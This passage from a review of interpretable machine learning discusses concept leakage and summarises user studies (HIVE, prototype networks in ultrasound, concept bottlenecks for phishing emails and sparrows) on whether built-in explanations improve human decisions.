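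Part of the accuracy loss came from training. Tapli and colleagues trained the concept model's head both to imitate the ordinary classifier's scores and to predict the correct labels. In one ResNet-50 model, this raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 82.27 to 85.47 percent without changing the design. They caution that models trained this way still need checks for leakage.

Their test with meaningless concepts suggests that leakage is likely. Even with their non-linear layer, a model with random strings as concepts classified roughly 60 percent of the photographs correctly, about 25 points less than with relevant concepts. Guessing would give 1 percent. A model with sensible concept names can use the same hidden information, so the small accuracy gap between it and the ordinary classifier may understate how much accuracy it would lose if it predicted from the named concepts alone.

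## Do built-in explanations help people decide?

People usually decide somewhat better with a self-interpretable model than on their own, but most of the gain comes from seeing the model's prediction. Showing them the explanation too has added a small gain at best, and few studies were large enough to distinguish that gain from chance.

### Four things to measure

Liking an explanation, predicting the model's answers, catching its errors and making better decisions are separate outcomes, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. For example, a birdwatcher may find it convincing that a network calls a bird a western grebe because of its long white neck, but still be unable to predict the network's next answer, notice its mistakes or identify more birds with its help.

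Some studies measure only whether people find the explanations convincing. *ProtoSSL* (2026) asked participants whether the match between a heart recording and a prototype was convincing. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for masses in medical images. She found 89 percent of them convincing when the network predicted a malignant mass and 50 percent when it predicted a benign one. Her ratings don't show whether the explanations would have changed her diagnoses. In their survey of medical prototype networks, Le and colleagues found only two studies that tested explanations with people, and only one measured clinicians' decisions.

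### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested three self-interpretable networks and the post-hoc tool Grad-CAM in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. The species names were hidden in both tasks, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

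| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, participants picked the right species 26.4 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0 percent with BagNet, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

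BagNet's results show that a faithful explanation can be hard to use. BagNet predicts the species whose heat map has the highest total, and it had the best average score on the FunnyBirds benchmark. But when participants had to say which of four species it had predicted, they were right only 50.4 percent of the time when it was correct and 30.0 percent when it was wrong, probably because the four heat maps looked too similar.

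For the prototype networks, participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's either. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown with manipulated photographs that a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments, and this study found the same mismatch in ordinary photographs.

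*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants could not follow the networks' procedure. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in pilot tests found the full ones overwhelming. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision nodes, and the study asked participants about only the last two.

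Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would choose a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one.

### How many concepts can people use?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that are weighted sums of concepts, like those of a concept bottleneck with a linear head. The 125 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of places and tried to predict the model's answer. Three groups marked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the computer used their answers to calculate scores for four classes. A fourth group saw example images for each class.

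| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column counts the highest-scoring class as the prediction. The study used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would have given the model's answer, so the errors came from people misjudging the concepts. Longer lists took more time without making the model easier to predict. At the same pace, checking all 112 concepts of a typical bird model would take more than two minutes per photograph.

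Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, but this limit rests mainly on participants' preferences. When participants could choose from 4 to 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent preferred 64. No participant attempted the prediction task with more than 32 concepts.

### How people correct concepts

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by inserting true concept values from a dataset. Real users also change concepts to see what happens. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) observed 104 lay participants playing Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Of the 243 changes participants made to concepts, 160 looked like experiments, such as setting a concept to an intermediate value or changing it repeatedly.

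Showing the concepts seemed to help players choose the best move. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose it 91.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for those who saw only the model's advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 percent. The combined difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which assumes in advance that explanations can't do harm. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain, and 29 of the 52 players who had this option never used it.

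In a second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with help from a model that was right on about 70 percent of them. When the doctors left the model's concepts unchanged, they agreed with its diagnosis 82 percent of the time, which suggests they trusted it too much. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66 percent of the time. Making changes may have prompted them to be more critical, or they may have made changes because they already disagreed. Their accuracy was about 78 percent either way. Every doctor could change concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's diagnoses.

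### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with the estimates of a modified ProtoPNet, and finally with its prototypes and heat maps as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the estimates, and to 14.3 days when the explanations were added. Only the first improvement was significant, and the second may partly reflect practice, since everyone completed the stages in the same order. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting its estimates.

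The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians. Six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

Nicolson and colleagues also measured *appropriate reliance*, which means moving toward the network's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and not moving toward it otherwise. For example, if a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the network estimates 24 and the true age is 25, moving to 22 is appropriate. Clinicians responded appropriately 65.8 percent of the time with estimates alone and 69.2 percent with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence, however, rose slightly but significantly with explanations.

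### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest test of concept bottlenecks as decision aids is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items without learning the right answers. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and were right on exactly eight of the ten items. The table shows participants' accuracy with four levels of support:

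| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can edit | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups with a model did significantly better than the group without one, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without a model, but neither did significantly better than the label-only group. The label alone multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated factor of about 1.4 in both studies. The estimate for sparrows was less precise, so the results don't show that the label helped with emails but not with sparrows.

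Someone who always accepted the label would have been right 80 percent of the time, only 3 points below the best groups' accuracy. To do better, people have to notice the model's mistakes. On emails the model misclassified, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). There was no significant difference of this kind for sparrows.

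The sparrow study also has a possible confound. All participants saw example photographs of both species, but only the concept groups read a list of six features and which species each one indicates. They may have done better because they had learned what to look for rather than because they knew what the model had detected. Adding a group that read the list but didn't see the model's concept values could separate the two effects.

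Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people who took part in the sparrow study, 196 of them for failing an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the unsupported group and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. If the checks removed mostly careless people, the remaining unsupported participants were unusually careful, and the study may understate the benefit of the model.

### Did editing the concepts help?

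About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without these 30 participants, the sparrow group with editable concepts improves from 83 to 86 percent accuracy, which is significantly better than the label-only group's 79 percent (p = 0.049). But the comparison is no longer fully randomized. People who edit concepts may be more motivated, and the label-only group still includes its least motivated members.

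Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not improve results comparably for emails. Their detailed results weaken this reply. With the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to the label alone, rose from about 1.15 to 1.4 times in the email study and from 1.4 to 1.9 times in the sparrow study. The email result did not reach significance, but it changed in the direction expected from self-selection. Motivation may also matter more for unfamiliar birds, because looking carefully at the photograph can be enough to identify them.

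How people used the editing feature is better evidence. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5 percent of those it had detected correctly. They identified 88 percent of the birds correctly when they made a change and 79 percent when they did not. This difference remained among people who edited at least once, so it doesn't only reflect who chose to edit. They may still have edited more often when the bird's features were easy to see. For emails, accuracy was about the same with and without changes.

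Editing concepts did not clearly increase trust. The groups with a model gave similar overall trust ratings in both studies. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the model's errors may have made them more realistic about it.

### Short explanations in familiar words

These studies support starting with a handful of concepts, although none establishes an exact limit. A short list can leave out much of the reason for a prediction. To address this, Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections from their network, which raised the average share of its reasoning that four prototypes accounted for from 42 to 80 percent.

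The words in an explanation should refer to things a user can check. When two of the researchers independently labeled the concepts in the sparrow and email studies, they agreed on 90 percent of the labels for sparrows but only 74 percent for emails. If researchers can't agree whether an email has an "operational tone", a user can hardly tell whether the model has detected it correctly.

Using terms from the user's own field may also help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations in dermatological terms increased doctors' confidence and trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, such explanations raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points over AI without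 explanations. These results concern the wording of the explanations, so post-hoc explanations in the same terms might work equally well.

Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand, but at least one new name was less accurate. The unit trained to detect a brown crown appeared as "crested head", although a crest is a tuft of feathers and not a color. People still classified the sparrows better with these concepts than without support. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned.

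### Untested tasks

Both tasks in the largest study had only two possible answers. With 200 bird species, people would probably need more help, but they would also have more concepts to check. None of these studies tested additive curves, learned equations or language models with built-in concepts. They also measured only first reactions, whereas a doctor might use such a system for years and learn when to ignore it. The most useful missing study of experts would randomly assign a large group of them to work alone, with predictions only, or with predictions and built-in explanations.
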